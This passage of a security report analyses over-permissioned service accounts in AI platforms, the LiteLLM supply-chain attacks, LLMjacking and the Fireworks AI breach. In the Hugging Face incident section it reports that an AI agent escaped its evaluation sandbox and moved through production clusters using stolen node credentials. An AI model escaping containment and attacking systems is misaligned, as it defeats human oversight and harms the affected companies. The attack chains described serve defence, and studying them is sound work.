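| Chatbot's model bucket | read | read, overwrite | directly |
| Another team's model bucket | – | read, overwrite | directly |
| Request logs | – | read | directly |
| Image registry | read | read, overwrite | directly |
| Cluster | – | – | through the altered maintenance image |
| Gateway key store | – | – | through a pod running as the gateway account |
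| Pipeline secrets | – | – | not reached |
| Repository | – | – | not reached |

The serving account can therefore reach six of the eight resources, though it needs only two. It has no direct permissions on the cluster or the key store, so someone who reviewed only its own permissions would not see that it can reach them.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to what to fix first. If the company removed only the registry write permission, the reach would fall from six resources to four. Removing the other four unused permissions instead would also reduce the reach to four, but those four would include the cluster and the provider keys.

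The result would change if the cluster identified images by a hash of their contents instead of by a movable tag, because it then wouldn't run the overwritten image. The calculation also assumes that the weights are in a format that holds only numbers. Many models instead use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. In that case, an intruder who overwrites the other team's model could also take over that team's serving account. If the company runs its pipeline jobs as pods in the same cluster, an intruder with administrator rights there can take the jobs' secrets and tokens and so reach all eight resources.

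### Where the excess comes from

Cloud platforms create some over-permissioned accounts themselves, such as Google Cloud's default service accounts with the Editor role. Google Cloud says it grants this role automatically only for convenience, and that its services work without it. An organisation can turn off the automatic grant, but default accounts that already have the role keep it.

Predefined roles are another source of excess permissions, because an operator who needs one permission has to accept the others in the role. The storage roles in the vLLM and Seldon tutorials are examples. A custom role avoids this, but the operator has to know exactly which permissions the program needs.

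Sharing an account between programs gives each program the permissions of all the others and hides the excess. If the other team's model servers ran under the chatbot's serving account, the logs would show that account reading both buckets. Its permission gap would appear to be four instead of five, even though the chatbot's pods could still read a model they don't need.

The remaining excess permissions are ones that nobody removes. Even a permission that a program uses may be excessive most of the time. The chatbot's pod reads the weights when it starts but keeps its access to the bucket for as long as it runs. For programs whose needs change like this, Google Cloud suggests giving each part its own account and having a separate component issue short-lived tokens when needed.

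AWS and Google Cloud both offer tools that estimate the permission gap. AWS advises customers to use IAM Access Analyzer to compare their AI agents' roles with the actions in their activity logs. The tool then proposes narrower permissions. Google's equivalent is role recommendations. Google also offers "lateral movement insights", which list the service accounts in one project that can impersonate accounts in another. These insights show some of the "can act as" links that the permission gap leaves out.

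A tool that relies on logs can only report activity from the period they cover, so it may recommend removing a permission that the company needs once a year to restore a backup. It may also recommend keeping a permission that only an intruder has used.

### Identities that Google creates for Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for training and serving models. Much of it runs in Google-owned tenant projects, while the customer's data stays in the customer's own project. To work across the two, Google creates and manages service accounts, called service agents, that have permissions in the customer's project. Customers may not know these accounts exist.

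Since 2024, researchers at XM Cyber and at Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, have obtained the credentials of three Google-managed accounts on this platform, each by two routes. Both companies sell products for finding this kind of weakness, but they tested real Google services and published Google's replies.

Google's Custom Code Service Agent is the account that runs customers' training jobs. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, showed that a user with only the permission to create a custom training job could run code as this agent. The agent could read, create and delete any storage bucket in the customer's project, and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google fixed the problem.

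*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes how two XM Cyber researchers reached the same agent in January through Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads AI workloads over many machines. Google attaches the agent to the main machine of each Ray cluster. The researchers needed only the permissions in the supposedly read-only Vertex AI Viewer role. A link in Google's web console opened a command line on the main machine, where they had full control and could request the agent's token.

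The agent's role includes permission to get tokens for other service accounts, which would have greatly extended its access. The token's limited scope (a restriction on which Google services accept it) stopped the researchers from using this permission, but they could still read and write to storage buckets, logs and BigQuery. Google Cloud nonetheless advises customers not to rely on scopes, because a scope can't restrict a program to one particular bucket.

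AI agents that customers deploy on Vertex AI Agent Engine run by default under an account called the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. Shparaga and Hasson found that anyone allowed to update a deployed agent could add code to one of its tools, and that this code could take the service agent's token the next time someone used the tool. An attacker with the token could read every chat session, the agents' stored memories and the contents of storage buckets. The attacker didn't need any storage permission in the victim's project, because Agent Engine accepted code from a public bucket in any account.

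In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported the same storage permissions in a different scenario, where a company unknowingly deploys a malicious agent, such as one that a stranger has shared online. The test agent obtained the service agent's token and could read every bucket in the customer's project.

The token also gave the researchers access to some of Google's private image repositories, and they downloaded the software that Agent Engine runs on. The token's scopes also covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't change those scopes. The service agent has no permission to use these services by default, so the scopes alone didn't give the researchers access to them.

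Each deployed model runs under an account called custom-online-prediction in Google's tenant project. In *ModeLeak*, researchers deployed a poisoned model in a test project and found that this account's read-only access was enough to copy every other model deployed from the project. The copies included adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning produces, which even the owner can't export through the console. Google said it had fixed this too.

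In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) obtained the token of an account with the same name and could again read other deployments' models, including a complete one with its trained weights. Hadad could also use the token to see the names of all BigQuery datasets and tables in the customer's project, and who had access to the datasets.

Hadad, of Unit 42, carried out an attack that needed no access to the victim's project. Google's Python library for Vertex AI uploaded models to a bucket with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An attacker could create that bucket first, wait for a model to arrive, and swap the file in the 2.5 seconds before Google's service read it. Google rated the report top severity and completed its fix in version 1.148.0, released on 15 April 2026. The fix adds a random part to the bucket's name and checks who owns the bucket. Hadad mentions no change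 to what the serving account may read.

Google's replies to the other two reports in 2026 were different. It told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team. After Unit 42's report on Agent Engine, it rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account. It also told Unit 42 that the service agent can't alter the production images, so an intruder couldn't use it to tamper with other customers' agents.

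Google has a reasonable case on agent updates, because whoever deploys code can normally act as the identity that runs it. The Viewer role is much harder to defend, because an administrator who grants a read-only role has no reason to expect it to include full control of a machine or write access to the company's data.

Google's fixes in 2024 and April 2026 closed specific routes to these service accounts, but researchers later found new routes to two of the accounts. Narrower default permissions would have limited all of these attacks and would also limit any not yet discovered. Until Google changes the defaults, Agent Engine customers can get most of that benefit by supplying their own service account.

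Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes a takeover similar to the one in Vertex AI, but in Dialogflow, Google's service for building conversational agents. Someone with access to one Dialogflow agent could obtain the token of the service agent behind it. Tenable calls the flaw critical in the text of its advisory but gives it a severity rating of "Low".

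### Amazon's default role for AI agents

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore runs customers' AI agents on AWS. Its starter toolkit sets up an agent together with the agent's memory, image repository and role. AWS promotes this feature with the line "One command creates everything you need".

In April 2026, Unit 42 reported that the role created this way covers the whole AWS account instead of the one agent. An intruder who takes over any agent with the default role can do the following:

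| Permission | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Download images | every image repository in the account, including those of unrelated programs |
| Read and change agents' memory | every agent's stored conversations, if the intruder knows the memory's identifier |
| Run code in a code interpreter | every interpreter in the account, each with its own role |
| Start an agent | every other agent in the account |

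The memory identifiers end in a random string, so an intruder can't easily guess them. But the researchers downloaded another agent's image and found that agent's identifier in a file inside. An intruder with permission to read images could therefore use the identifier to read the agent's conversations with its users or plant false memories in it, even though the image doesn't contain the conversations or memories.

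The interpreters may extend an intruder's reach further. They run code that agents write, and according to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, all code inside such a resource takes on the identity of the role attached to it. If one team gives its interpreter access to a customer database, an intruder in any other team's agent can run code in that interpreter and query the database, even if the agent itself has no permission to do so.

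The role can only download images, not replace them, so an attacker can't use it to move from the registry to the cluster as in the chatbot example. The wide access is still hard to justify, since an agent has no obvious need for every other agent's source code or memories.

AWS agreed that the role violates the principle of least privilege and told the researchers that it "should never be used in a production system". It added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) reports that the toolkit was still creating the over-permissioned role in June.

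AWS provides this warning, whereas Google's default agent had no such label when researchers tested it. But a warning only helps people who act on it. A prototype that works tends to stay in use, and replacing its role means finding out which permissions it needs. A company can avoid that work later by giving each agent its own role from the start. The toolkit lets users supply one, although AWS notes that using its build service always creates a separate role for building the agent's image.

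### From one pod to the whole cluster

A company that runs its own Kubernetes cluster can avoid these platform accounts, but a cluster has default identities too. Kubernetes normally places a token for the pod's service account inside every pod, where any program can read it. The token does little harm if the account has no permissions, but it becomes dangerous when an operator gives a namespace's default account more permissions for one program, as in Google's tutorial with the tpu-reader-sa account. A model server that only loads weights from a bucket and answers requests doesn't need to call Kubernetes, so the operator can switch this token off.

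The machines in the cluster, called nodes, have their own credentials, which let them join the cluster, download images and run pods. In the cloud, a node gets its credentials from a metadata service, an internal address that programs on the machine can query. If the operator hasn't blocked pods from reaching this service, a program in a pod can request the node's credentials and act as the node.

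Excess permissions matter more for model platforms than for most services because model platforms often run other people's code. A customer's training job is a program, and a model in pickle format can contain executable code.

Wiz tested this in 2024 on Hugging Face, which lets users upload a model and try it on the site's servers. The researchers uploaded a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that ran their code when the server loaded it. Hugging Face scanned for malicious pickle files, but it ran even the models it had marked as dangerous, because so many users still depended on the format.

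The code ran in a pod on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, and got the node's credentials from the metadata service. To sign in to Kubernetes as the node, the researchers also needed the cluster's name. The node's role could list machines by default, and they found the name in the machines' labels. Once signed in, they could read secrets that would have let them move through the cluster and possibly reach other customers' models.

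Wiz described pod access to the metadata service as a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default on EKS. It recommended using a newer version of the service with a hop limit, which restricts how many network steps a reply can travel. A suitable limit lets replies reach programs running directly on the node but not those in ordinary pods.

The researchers found another problem in Spaces, where users host AI applications. Finished applications ran in a well-isolated environment, but the machines that built their images could connect to a registry shared by many customers, where the researchers could have downloaded or overwritten any image. An intruder could have used this access to put code into other customers' applications, just as the chatbot's serving account could alter the maintenance program. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* covered the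 company's response to both findings.

Wiz's *SAPwned* describes a complete takeover of SAP AI Core, SAP's service for training and running models. The researchers began as ordinary customers running a training job. SAP stopped the job's pod from running as an administrator and used a proxy to restrict its network traffic. But the researchers could run the pod under the proxy's own user ID, which was exempt from the restrictions.

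Once on the internal network, the researchers found a server that installed software in the cluster and accepted commands without a login. They used it to start a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster. This gave them other customers' secrets, including keys to accounts outside SAP, such as customers' own AWS accounts. They also found keys that let them read and replace SAP's own images.

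A tool that measures permission gaps would probably have found nothing wrong with the training job's account. The excess rights belonged to the installation server, which the job could use because the server required no login. To calculate accurately what an account can reach, a company therefore has to include services that accept requests from anyone on the network, as well as the permissions it has listed.

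SAP fixed the first flaw about three weeks after Wiz's report of 25 January 2024. Twelve days later, the researchers got around the fix with two new vulnerabilities. SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by 15 May, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

### The same weakness in a real intrusion

In July 2026, an intruder used node credentials to move through Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset made one of the company's data-processing workers run the intruder's code. The intruder then gained access to the node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

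Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* identifies the AI agent behind the intrusion as an OpenAI model that had escaped from its evaluation sandbox. The recovered log contains about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) explains how the agent gained more permissions inside the clusters. The metadata service gave it the node's credentials, and EKS accepted them, as in Wiz's test two years earlier. Wiz had broken in through the servers that run models, while this agent came in through a worker that processes datasets. The protections that followed the 2024 report evidently either didn't cover those workers or were no longer in place.

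The agent also requested service account tokens from Kubernetes by the normal method, which the identity it was using had permission to do, and received tokens valid for 24 hours. It was also helped by an over-permissioned cluster role, a set of permissions that can apply across all of a cluster's namespaces. According to trackr.live, this role was the most damaging of the faults. Each of these steps used valid credentials and granted permissions, so keeping Kubernetes up to date wouldn't have prevented them.

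Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and its container images and published packages were clean. The company closed the routes that let datasets run code, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened its admission controls, the checks that decide which pods a cluster will accept.

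## Two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026, step by step

In March and again in October 2026, intruders published malicious versions of the model gateway LiteLLM. Both times, they used leaked credentials and identities that could do more than their tasks required, rather than a flaw in the gateway's own code. The company has described both attacks in enough detail to identify the permission behind each step.

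### Why a gateway is worth attacking

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) calls LiteLLM the most popular open-source gateway. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the gateway holds the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems.

Suppose the chatbot's company has six applications that all use the same four model providers. Without a gateway, each application stores four keys, so 24 copies need protecting. A gateway stores the four keys in one place and gives each application only a virtual key. A thief who breaks into one application then gets much less, but one who breaks into the gateway gets all four provider keys. Removing excess permissions from the gateway's account doesn't prevent this, because the account must be able to read those keys.

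Shriki's team at Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers that were reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login.

LiteLLM's own pipeline also held many provider keys, because the company tests its software against the providers it supports. An intruder there could steal those keys directly, as well as the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

### March: from Trivy's pipeline to LiteLLM's

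The first attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. A group called TeamPCP exploited the `pull_request_target` fault in one of Trivy's workflows and took over aqua-bot, a service account that could publish releases. On 1 March, Aqua revoked the credentials it knew about but missed some.

On 19 March the group used aqua-bot to publish an altered version of Trivy, 0.69.4. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group distributed it through GitHub and several image registries. The group also moved 75 of the 76 version tags of the action that runs Trivy in other projects' pipelines. A fake checkout action inserted the backdoor during the build, so it never entered Trivy's repository and reading the source code there would not have revealed it.

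Controlling a scanner is useful to an attacker because companies run scanners automatically in pipelines that often hold secrets. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign through npm, Aqua's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI. Akamai (2026) dates the malicious updates to KICS, a Checkmarx scanner, to 23 March, the day before the attack on LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to scan the company's software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three causes of the compromise. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a commercial pipeline service. That environment contained the release credentials as long-lived secrets. The scan installed Trivy without specifying an exact version. According to their account, the altered scanner read the secrets,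 and the attackers then used them to publish LiteLLM releases.

Boost Security found that the scan job had access to more than 230 secrets. They included secrets that a code vulnerability scanner does not need: the PyPI publishing token, GitHub tokens, credentials for three clouds, the addresses of production databases, and keys for every model provider that LiteLLM works with.

It is less certain that this job leaked the token. Boost Security checked a sample of the job's runs between 19 and 24 March, and all had installed Trivy 0.69.3, the clean version. LiteLLM's GitHub workflows didn't use the hijacked action either. If Trivy was the source, another job or a developer's computer most likely downloaded the altered program directly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the token's exposure to Trivy, but doesn't identify the machine.

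### Two malicious releases

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's release pipeline. Its malicious code ran only in programs that loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to Integrity360, and added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and any secrets in environment variables.

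The new file had a bug that made it start more and more copies of itself. It crashed a system at the research company FutureSearch, whose staff then discovered the malware. A researcher posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48.

By then or soon afterwards, the attackers also controlled the chief executive's GitHub account, and at 12:49 they used it to close the warning without comment. Other accounts, probably stolen from real developers, filled the page with replies such as "Thanks, that helped!" Boost Security counted 293 such replies among 334 comments.

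At 12:58 the attackers began making LiteLLM's private repositories public, exposing 70 in just over three minutes. Several were named after customers' production systems, and one contained a private key in a project for generating software licences. The attackers could do this because the account had permission to make every private repository public, a permission its owner probably rarely needed.

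### Downloads and victims

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is much more credible. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 installs, even if every one fetched a malicious version. The first public warning also came 69 minutes after the first upload.

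Download counts are a poor measure of how many victims there were, because a pipeline that reinstalls its packages for every job may account for hundreds of downloads, and a download to an isolated machine may expose no secrets. LiteLLM's usual 15 to 20 million installs a week are an even poorer guide, because they show only how many installations might have been at risk. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs during the attack fetched the latest version.

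The March attack did not affect companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, because that image uses fixed versions of its dependencies. The people at risk had installed the Python package that day without specifying a version. Sometimes they did so unknowingly, because another package they installed, such as an AI agent framework, depended on LiteLLM. The attack therefore probably affected developers' computers and pipelines more than running gateways.

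TeamPCP's campaign continued on 27 March with malicious releases of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. According to Akamai, the ransomware group Vect then announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which increased the danger to anyone whose credentials TeamPCP had already stolen. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Australian police have since charged two alleged members of TeamPCP.

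### The rebuilt pipeline

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced the affected credentials and deleted about 6,000 open branches. It also brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. On 30 March, six days after the attack, it announced a new pipeline.

Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes the main changes. LiteLLM began running tests and security scans in isolated environments and publishing releases from a separate repository. It adopted trusted publishing, PyPI's form of federated sign-in, signed its Docker images, and prevented changes to the tags of published releases on Docker Hub.

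To use trusted publishing, LiteLLM had to move its PyPI releases off CircleCI, because PyPI accepted trusted publishing only from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. The company also announced in *April Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaffer) that only an internal staging branch could push to the main branch in future.

These changes dealt with the causes of the March attack. An altered scanner would now run in an environment with fewer secrets, and there was no long-lived PyPI token for it to steal. But an intruder who controlled the release pipeline could still publish through it, and the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation had that control.

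### October: a key that nobody revoked

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the second attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM uploaded a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents that was separate from the gateway.

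The company soon noticed the error, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. The file remained accessible after the overwrite, and LiteLLM's account of the attack links to it.

The key still worked 136 days later. On 10 October an intruder used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that the agents needed to open pull requests. It was the organisation owner's personal login token, not a service account's. It had been issued through GitHub's command-line tool, and nobody had restricted its permissions.

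The intruder now had the owner's access to all of LiteLLM's repositories, because the automated system held the owner's own token. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before making sensitive changes in a browser, but not when a program uses this type of token.

That evening, the intruder used the token to get more credentials. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the intruder pushed temporary branches to two repositories at about 22:11 UTC. The branches contained workflows that sent the pipeline's secrets to an outside address. Minutes later, the intruder deleted the records of both workflow runs.

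The stolen secrets included the personal GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer permissions. The intruder also obtained credentials for several other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to model providers.

### Publishing through the official pipeline

The intruder next tried to make the repository that builds LiteLLM's releases pull its code from somewhere else. Only a few people could approve changes to that repository, and the intruder couldn't get the change merged, even with several stolen identities.

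Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on 21 October, the intruder used the owner's token to get around the refusal, overriding the repository's protections and pushing the change directly. The pipeline would now fetch LiteLLM from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the official "BerriAI/litellm".

Publishing still required an approval. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule because it temporarily wanted to publish releases and fixes more often. Any engineer could now start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The intruder did both alone, starting the release with one engineer's token and approving it with another's.

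| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53–11:54 | The intruder deletes the pipeline's run records |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines it |
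| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the affected Docker tags |
| by about 16:10 | Someone is trying stolen AWS credentials |

The release went out at about 4:40 in the morning in California. Wang writes that the Docker images took longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the registry. Restricting that access was sensible, but it also slowed the response, so a company with few authorised people needs at least one of them on call.

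Some of the protections added in March didn't help. LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a user who checked the image's signature would probably have accepted it. Blocking changes to old release tags didn't help either, because this was a new release. General tags such as `latest` and `main-stable`, which are supposed to move to new versions, were updated to point to it.

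LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and announced on 15 November that it would sign releases without a stored key.

### What the October release exposed

Martin reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, less than half the number in March. But this time the malware also reached the official Docker images, which companies use to run their gateways. According to Cornelißen, it took provider keys from the gateway's database and requested the machine's cloud credentials from the metadata service.

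*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026) describes how the malicious code used Python's start-up mechanism, as the code in version 1.82.8 had. It could therefore run on a machine with LiteLLM installed even if nobody was using LiteLLM. Customers with LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

If the chatbot's cluster had downloaded the `main-stable` image that day, the malware could have taken the keys to all four providers. A gateway pinned to the hash of an earlier image would have kept running the clean version. The gateway account would have had the same permissions in both cases, so the outcome depends on how the company chooses its images.

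Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models they could use. Wiz associates this pattern with LLMjacking. PyPI had quarantined the package almost three hours earlier, but that didn't revoke the credentials the malware had already stolen. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

After the March attack, PyPI recommended that developers set their installers to ignore releases less than three days old. That setting would have protected them from all three malicious LiteLLM versions, because PyPI quarantined each within three hours. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a tool that identifies vulnerabilities and lets those fixes through.

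### The permission behind each step

For each step, the table gives a narrower permission or a shorter lifetime that would have interrupted it. The steps at Trivy and LiteLLM are based on the most likely explanation of the March attack.

| Attack | What made the step possible | What would have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|
| March | Trivy's workflow ran a stranger's code with valuable credentials | a read-only token and no other secrets for jobs that run strangers' code |
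| March | aqua-bot could publish releases and move existing tags | no permission to move tags, and a separate approval for each release |
| March | some stolen credentials survived Aqua's rotation | credentials that expire within an hour |
| March | LiteLLM's scan job could read more than 230 secrets | permission to read the code, with no secrets |
| March | the PyPI token worked from any computer | permission to publish only from the release job |
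| October | the agent platform's master key worked for 136 days after it leaked | a limited key with a short lifetime |
| October | the agents' GitHub token had an owner's permissions | permission only to propose changes from a fork |
| October | workflows on new branches could read engineers' tokens | no personal tokens in the pipeline, and secrets only for approved branches |
| October | the owner's token could override the release repository's protections | no owner token in any automated system |
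| October | any two engineers could start and approve a release | approval only from the office device |

If aqua-bot had been unable to move existing tags, fewer projects would have run the altered scanner. But the group could still have published version 0.69.4 and waited for pipelines to install it, so releases would also have needed a separate approval.

In March, removing the secrets from LiteLLM's scan job would have been enough only if that job leaked the PyPI token. Trusted publishing would also have prevented a leak from another job or a developer's computer. But it might not have stopped the attackers, who also controlled the chief executive's GitHub account. If that account had enough permissions, they could have tried to publish through the pipeline, as the intruder did in October.

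The relaxed approval rule probably wasn't the decisive mistake in the October attack, since, as Wang points out, someone with an owner's token could have weakened or removed it anyway. LiteLLM believes the intruder used the engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. This is plausible, although the intruder had already overridden the repository's protections at least half an hour before publication, and the release still went ahead. The office device would have been a reliable barrier only if the rule requiring it had been stored where a GitHub owner couldn't change it.

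An owner can also change which branches receive pipeline secrets, so the intruder could have removed that restriction. Keeping the engineers' personal tokens out of the pipeline would have been safer, because changing its settings could not then have exposed them.

The two earliest steps offered the best chances to stop the October attack. If LiteLLM had revoked the master key in May, this intruder couldn't have used it in October. If the agents' GitHub token had been limited to proposing changes from a fork, even someone with the master key would have needed LiteLLM's staff to accept the malicious code. The refused merge suggests that staff review could work.

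Agents can easily work from a fork of a public repository like LiteLLM's. In a private repository, they often need to push branches directly. Blocking them from editing workflow files isn't enough, because they could still change a script that an existing workflow runs, as the wfx-loot attackers did in November. Jobs on the agents' branches would therefore have to run without deployment secrets until a person had reviewed the code.

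## What intruders do with serving access, and how often they come this way

Intruders with stolen credentials have taken computing capacity, customers' data and at least some model weights from AI companies and their clients. They have also altered software around models, such as a gateway and a coding extension. The evidence that intruders could alter the models themselves still comes from researchers' tests. The large incident-response studies don't separate model services from other systems, so it is harder to establish how often intruders reach those services through service accounts and pipelines.

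### Computing capacity

LLMjacking is the best documented of these thefts, probably because the stolen capacity appears on the victim's bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers cases that Mandiant investigated in 2026. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. In some incidents the thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off their access. These are the worst cases, and a typical loss is presumably smaller.

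A company billed $100,000 a day for stolen model access would owe $1 million after ten days. Cryptojacking, in which thieves mine cryptocurrency on the victim's machines, usually costs the victim money more slowly. A model provider charges for each request, and a thief can send requests for many paying customers at once, so the bill isn't limited by the machines the victim already rents.

The most common way in was an exposed or stolen cloud identity token, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Google's category includes cloud access credentials, service account keys, GitHub personal access tokens and active session tokens, so it mixes employees' logins with machine identities.

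Several of the intrusions began with a machine's credential. A group that Google calls UNC6993 used a misconfigured service account key to break into a cloud instance, then gained access to a model provider's API. Others used a service account key with broad permissions over a whole project, or model keys that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. One intruder read private repositories with a stolen personal access token, then exploited a suspected flaw in a web application running in a container.

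Other thieves targeted people. Some took over employees' cloud credentials and created new access keys, which work without a second factor. UNC6993 also ran a fake sign-up page for a group of AI users, where it told visitors to open the real model service, copy a block of data containing their active access token, and paste it into a form.

Excess permissions helped the thieves after they got in. Some service accounts could create tokens for other accounts, which a chatbot's serving account has no need to do. The thieves used this permission to get temporary credentials for more powerful accounts, then copied database passwords, infrastructure credentials and third-party API keys from the victims' secret stores.

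Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in and others in making money from the access. The latter run services that Google calls "LLM Mixers", which combine stolen access from many victims and resell it to criminal customers. Much like a company's own model gateway, a mixer puts one address in front of many keys. If a victim revokes one key, the operator can presumably send requests through another, so buyers may hardly notice.

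Thieves can also start new GPU machines on the victim's account. This requires permission to create machines, whereas reselling model access requires only a stolen provider key.

Blackpanda's *LLMjacking* (2026) is a rare account of an attack on a single victim, a logistics group in Singapore. A month before the attack, someone had offered one of the company's credentials on a criminal marketplace, and nobody at the company knew. The attacker reused a live login session, which the investigators think an infostealer had copied from a device the company didn't manage. That session led to administrator rights in a development environment, where the company had not applied least privilege. The attacker was denied the same rights in production, where it had, but could use either environment to run models. The attacker took no data and left no way back in. Blackpanda sells incident response, but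 its account is useful because it identifies the excess permission.

Among cloud break-ins in general, theft of computing capacity is much less common than theft of data. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), intruders went after data in 73% of Mandiant's cloud cases in the second half of 2025. In 5%, they hijacked cloud infrastructure, mainly to support further attacks. LLMjacking may have raised the hijacking share since then, and Google expects criminals to come to prefer it to cryptojacking.

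### Data and weights at Fireworks AI

Intruders broke into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. The company runs open models for other companies and helps them adapt those models to their own data. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), summarising the company's first bulletin, reports that the intruder had reached environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored API keys and tokens as secrets in those variables. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or requests.

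The second break-in began on 23 October, when intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that access to reach the development machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. Revoking the credentials from the first break-in couldn't have prevented this, because the intruders came in through a different company.

On 9 November Fireworks published a longer list of losses. The intruders had reached account and billing information, including invoices and payment history. For a limited set of accounts, they had also reached secrets, datasets and unfinished or partial models. Fireworks doesn't store payment card numbers, so those were safe.

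Accounts of the stolen models differ. David describes "incomplete model weights", while Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) describes "incomplete models". Either phrase could mean part of a finished model's files or a full copy of a model still in training. A model with half its layers missing is nearly useless, but a copy saved late in training may work almost as well as the finished version. The base models on Fireworks are mostly open, so the valuable part is probably what a customer's own training added. The incident is therefore good evidence that intruders reached weights, but weak evidence that anyone obtained a working private model.

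Fireworks found no effect on its inference service, which answers customers' requests, or on its training toolkit. The intruders apparently took what they wanted from evaluation jobs, stored datasets and development machines. A company that guards only its model servers would leave all of these unprotected.

Fireworks hired Unit 42 to investigate, told the affected customers, and began revoking the compromised credentials and strengthening its security. By mid-November it had not disclosed how the intruders first got the internal credentials, so outsiders could not tell whether the first break-in began with a leaked key, a faulty pipeline or an employee's stolen login. The available reports also don't list which service accounts or permissions Fireworks changed, so it is unclear whether the company reduced each identity's access or only replaced its credentials.

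Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that sells access to language models. Bot Mutiny notes that it couldn't check this attribution. If Fireworks is right, a group that set out to steal computing capacity also took data, presumably because the same credentials gave access to both.

### What happened to Uber, Cursor and Notion

Three of Fireworks' customers have described what they lost. All three point to Fireworks, but David cautions that no public statement confirms that the same intrusion caused all three incidents.

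| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the misuse of its internal credentials |
| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 24 October | Intruders reach Fireworks' development machines |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace cache distributes a tampered extension |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about the theft |
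| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |
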